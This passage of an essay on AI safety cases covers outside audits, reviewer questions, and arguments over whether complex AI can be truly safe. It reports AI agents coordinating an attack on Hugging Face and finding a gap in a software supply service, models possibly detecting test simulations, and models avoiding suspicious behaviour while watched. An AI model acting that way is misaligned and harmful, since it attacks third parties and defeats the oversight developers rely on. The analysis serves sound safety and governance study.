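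Anthropic took a step towards outside review in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or otherwise act against its intentions in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR each wrote a critical review. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned parts of the argument. Anthropic has since made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy. Publishing the objections alongside the argument is good practice. But a year earlier Anthropic had described an upper limit on the probability as the ideal, and "very low" does not give one, so it can't be used in the formula for argument doubt.

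Failures in real use can defeat a safety case even after careful testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks and that failed in ways the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Developers should treat defeaters this way, although the new tests cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

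### Outside audits

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the remark in reporting OpenAI's new disclosure rules, under which the company's own senior safety staff decide which incidents need further investigation.

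Governments have so far required less than this. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release so it can assess the cybersecurity risks, but does not plan to publish the details of its framework. Secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents others from judging whether the assessment was any good.

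Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market tests. If he is right, the Act may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

Some legislators want outside audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. An auditor could check that a company followed its own procedures, but this would find little wrong at a firm whose procedures overlooked the main hazard. An auditor could also test whether the safety argument is right. This requires access to the model, the training records and the failed tests, enough time to study them, and the freedom to publish findings the company dislikes. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, and the company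 could redact their report.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a safety case for an AI system, whether from a hospital supplier or a frontier developer, could start with these questions.

1. What exactly is the claim? Nobody can test a statement that a system is "acceptably safe".

2. When did the writing begin, and what did it change? If the developer cannot name one design decision that the safety case altered, it probably wrote the case to justify a finished product.

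3. Which hazards are still open? The reviewer should ask for the full list, including those that nobody has classified.

4. Who tried to prove the case wrong? The answer should include their names, who paid them, what they could examine and what they found. In a complex system, an empty list of defeaters usually means that nobody looked hard.

5. Would the evidence look different if the system were dangerous? If not, the reviewer can set it aside, however much of it there is.

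6. Which assumptions do the proof, the tests and the monitors have in common? One wrong dose table can defeat all three.

7. What happens if the argument is wrong? The reviewer should put a pessimistic but plausible figure into the formula and see whether the total still meets the target.

8. Which further safeguards did the developer reject, and what would they have cost?

9. Who accepts the remaining risk, and does that person have the power to refuse? If other people would suffer the harm, the reviewer should also ask who spoke for them.

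10. When does the case expire? There should be a date, a list of changes that end it sooner, and a named person who will notice them and can take the system out of use.

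## Whether a complex AI system can be truly safe

Even with a sound safety case, the hypothetical dosing assistant could seriously harm three or four patients a year. One person may call it unsafe for that reason, while another calls it safe because clinicians harm ten times as many. They may agree on every number and disagree only about what "safe" means, since the word has at least three meanings.

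| Meaning | What it requires | For the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | No harm is possible | No order can ever injure a patient |
| Bounded risk | Harm is rarer than a stated limit, with stated confidence | With 95% confidence, fewer than one order in ten million does serious harm |
| Recoverability | People can contain and repair any harm | Someone can always reverse a wrong dose in time |

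A system can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. A spelling checker often makes mistakes, but the writer can undo them. The dosing assistant may meet its target and still kill a patient.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly use "safe" to mean that risk is bounded, and they rely on recoverability where society can accept some failures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, demands absolute safety from any AI that could end humanity.

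### The argument that every system eventually fails

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) begins with a long list of defeated security measures. Burglars have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, and forgers have copied banknotes and passports. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that people have made millions of attempts to improve safety and security, and that every one has eventually failed.

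The paper then lists AI failures from 1959 to 2016, including a warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. It concludes that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Joke-writing software will sometimes write jokes that aren't funny, and AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that human doctors would not. A single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, might be enough to cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

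The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. A list of failures leaves out systems that never failed, such as a lock that nobody picked before its building was demolished. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker tell anyone whose security system has not failed to "just wait longer", so no record of success could count against their claim. They also see an exponential trend in the AI failures they list, but the number of AI systems in use was growing too. The list includes a Go program's loss of one game to a champion in 2016, even though the program won the match four games to one.

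A failure to do X also isn't always harmful. A lift that won't move has failed, but it only delays its passengers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the interviewer says that getting a model to do something unintended is very different from getting it to kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that the damage is proportionate to what the system can do. That is a good reason to worry more about more capable systems, but we also need to know how likely the worst failures are.

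### What "eventually" assumes

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on, each assuming there has been none before. The chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The result depends heavily on how the yearly risk changes. These examples are invented.

| Yearly risk | Chance of failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
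|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| Starts at 1% and halves every year | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 1% in year one, 1/2% in year two, 1/3% in year three, and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth every year | 1.6% | Certain | Certain |

As long as no single year's risk reaches 100%, failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. They do if the risk stays constant, but not if it halves every year. In the third row, the risk keeps falling and failure is still certain, but the chance of failure would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. That eventual certainty doesn't matter to a hospital that plans to replace its software in ten years.

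Aviation regulators avoid this problem by applying a demanding safety standard to a limited period. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which is about 100 million to a billion flights.

So Yampolskiy's argument needs a premise about how risk changes over time. Repairs can reduce it, as in Bishop's model, but only if there are few enough faults. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers will have seen practically all its faults, and the second's only 1%. If they repair everything they have seen,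 the first system will be almost free of serious faults, but the second will still be 99% as dangerous as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that large language models resemble the second system. They expect minor failures to become less frequent as models improve, but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones. If they are right, the risk may stay close to constant. It could even rise, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones that may have new faults. Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore plausible for an endless series of increasingly powerful models, but a list of past failures does not establish it.

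### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy also has an argument that does not depend on history. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) points out that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it, that this checker needs a checker too, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human, whom nobody knows how to verify. A program that verifies itself does not solve the problem, because a faulty one might wrongly report that it is correct.

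This does rule out certainty, but each additional check can still reduce the doubt. In a hypothetical example, a proof has a one-in-three chance of containing an error, about the share of mathematical papers with errors in an estimate that Yampolskiy cites, and each checker independently misses an error 10% of the time. Once three checkers have approved the proof, the chance that it contains an error is about 1 in 2,000. A fourth approval would reduce it to about 1 in 20,000.

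The weak point, as with guards and redundant programs, is that the checkers may not fail independently. If 1% of errors fool every checker, perhaps because the checkers all learned the same wrong definition, the chance of an error never falls below about 1 in 200, however many checkers approve. A developer can lower that minimum by using different kinds of checker, such as a short program that many people have read and a specialist who looks for mistakes in the definitions. Yampolskiy accepts that confidence can keep rising, and says that such methods should give us as much assurance as we are willing to pay for. He applies the argument to his own paper, which he calls "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

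In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) also concedes that a simple program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable and "in every sense" safe, because people can verify its source code. But the endless chain of checkers applies to that program too, so by his account the chain alone does not make a system unsafe. The difference in his argument between the program and a superintelligence is how much each can do and how bad a mistake could be.

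He also argues that more capable systems are harder to predict and therefore harder to verify. He quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal verification, who says that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. This is true when nothing limits the behaviour, but engineers don't need to predict exactly where a drone will fly to prove that a suitable guard keeps it inside its permitted area. Nobody knows how to draw such a boundary around everything harmful that a general-purpose AI might do.

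Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also compare the problem to making a human being safe. Laws, religion, education and punishment have not stopped people from killing and cheating, and they suggest that people can hope only to keep such behaviour at a level society can live with. People therefore already live with bounded risk and recoverability, without absolute safety from one another. But they manage partly because one person can usually do only limited damage, and that limit would not apply to millions of copies of one AI model.

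### Can a well-run organisation prevent accidents?

Sociologists who study the organisations that run dangerous technology have debated whether serious accidents are inevitable. Charles Perrow thought they were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that extra safety devices made them more likely by adding complexity. Dulac and colleagues describe one of his examples, the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

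Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. In these "high-reliability organisations", as they called them, leaders gave safety a high priority, people close to a problem had the authority to act on it, equipment and staff had backups, and everyone was supposed to learn from near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his account of the more optimistic one. That school assumed that a well-designed organisation can compensate for people's weaknesses, including their imperfect rationality. This is close to the systems lesson that the Institute of Medicine drew from "to err is human".

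Sagan then examined American nuclear weapons, which appeared to have an excellent safety record. According to his book's publisher, his research in formerly classified archives uncovered a history of "close calls". In one case, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. It had been sent to monitor the early-warning radar there, as a backup in case the radar stopped reporting. *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, gives reasons for pessimism: backup devices often introduce hidden ways for parts to fail together, one failure quickly leads to others, and people's own interests keep them from learning enough from near-accidents.

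Dulac and colleagues criticise both schools. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can limit the harm from an accident without knowing what will cause it, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Dulac and colleagues also think the high-reliability researchers studied easier systems than they realised. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay landings in bad weather.

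They also question the definition of high reliability. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. By the rule of three, 30,000 successes without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. An organisation that could fail at any minute would have about 10,000 opportunities to fail each week.

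The optimistic findings are hard to apply to AI mainly because developers lack technical knowledge of their systems. La Porte and Consolini described organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and stable technical processes. Developers of large neural networks have neither. Aircraft carriers had gone through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, while an AI company may replace its model several times a year. The Space Shuttle may be a closer comparison. It had more than 4,000 critical components, and NASA had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with unresolved problems in them. After two decades, NASA still did not fully understand why foam broke off the fuel tank. It was also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, as AI companies are under pressure from competitors.

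The good practices are still worth copying. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe advise managers to pay attention to weak signals and not to explain away unusual events. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, senior NASA managers treated a foam strike like the many earlier ones that had done little damage. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An organisation that avoids this mistake will be safer, but it will not thereby gain the technical knowledge it lacks.

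Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, so "inevitable" could mean once a year or once in 10,000 years. The theory is more useful for comparing designs, such as the dosing assistant with and without a pharmacist's review.

### When the first failure is the last

Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience does not directly apply to systems whose risks are truly existential or irreversible. A patient's death is irreversible, but the hospital can investigate it and protect the next patient, whereas nobody would be left to do this after an accident that destroyed civilisation. For systems with risks of that kind, the only options left are absolute safety or a very strict limit on the risk.

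Their speculative scale of failure rates extends to 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, for existential risks. If this means one failure in a trillion hours of operation, the rule of three requires three trillion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 million years. A million copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. Nobody could run such a test in the real world, because a failure would cause the catastrophe that the test was meant to rule out. Testers would have to use a simulation, and the model might detect that it was in one.

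Even this limit might not be strict enough. Suppose a million copies run continuously for a century, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance per hour of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 58%. The right limit therefore depends heavily on how many copies are in use.

Yampolskiy concludes that there is no such thing as partial safety for existential risks. He has a point if he means that a small chance of extinction may still be unacceptable. But reducing that chance from 10% to 0.1% would be an enormous improvement, and a policy that treats the two as equally unsafe gives developers no reason to make that improvement.

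Bloomfield and Rushby also want people to stop treating "existential" risk as a single category. There are many levels of catastrophe below extinction, and smaller failures may add up to a large one. They think analysts should describe step by step how each catastrophe might happen. They consider current tests by red teams, groups that try to provoke harmful behaviour, far too weak for the dangers developers say they worry about. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development.

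In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby were less worried about AI that acts against humanity on its own. They argued that people are powerful because they can form teams with shared goals and coordinated plans, and that until AI can do this, we can always act together to outwit it. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. This may not be shared intention in the sense Bloomfield and Rushby meant, but it makes AI's lack of teamwork a poor safeguard.

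### What a developer can do instead

Even if nobody can show that a powerful system is safe enough as a whole, a developer may be able to prove that it cannot cause a particular harm. This is as close to absolute safety as engineers get, and it works for requirements such as a dose limit. But the proof covers only harms that somebody has thought of and defined, and a general-purpose model can cause many others. Guaranteed Safe AI has yet to solve this problem.

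Giving the system less authority reduces the harm it can do even when nobody has foreseen how it will fail. A model without access to a dispenser cannot give a patient a drug. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often less efficiently. Yampolskiy objects that restrictions on a superintelligence are at best temporary, because the system needs to find only one gap that its defenders missed. OpenAI's agents found such a gap in the service that supplied their software. His objection is much weaker for a small network that receives a few numbers and returns a dose.

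Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using near misses as an early warning, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. Developers could do this now, without having to predict every accident. But Sagan's research shows how an organisation with a good record can hide its near misses, even from itself. And if a system has thousands of very rare faults, as in Koopman's example, the one that causes the catastrophe may never have caused a near miss. A capable model might also avoid suspicious behaviour while people are watching.

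The remaining option is not to build the system. Yampolskiy favours this for superintelligence, and says in the interview that the only way to win this game is not to play. It is the only option that does not require anyone to estimate a tiny probability or trust a safeguard. But people would lose whatever good the system might have done, including any lives it would have saved. Every capable developer would also have to refrain, since one company's decision does not bind its competitors, and somebody would have to define what is prohibited and check that developers comply.

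Refusing the dosing assistant would have very different consequences. If the hospitals refuse it because it cannot be perfectly safe, their clinicians will go on writing about 36 seriously harmful orders a year. The hospitals can also stop using it after a failure. If a system might cause irreversible harm before its release, the company developing it has to decide much earlier whether it is too dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so a company that waits until release to make that decision may be too late.
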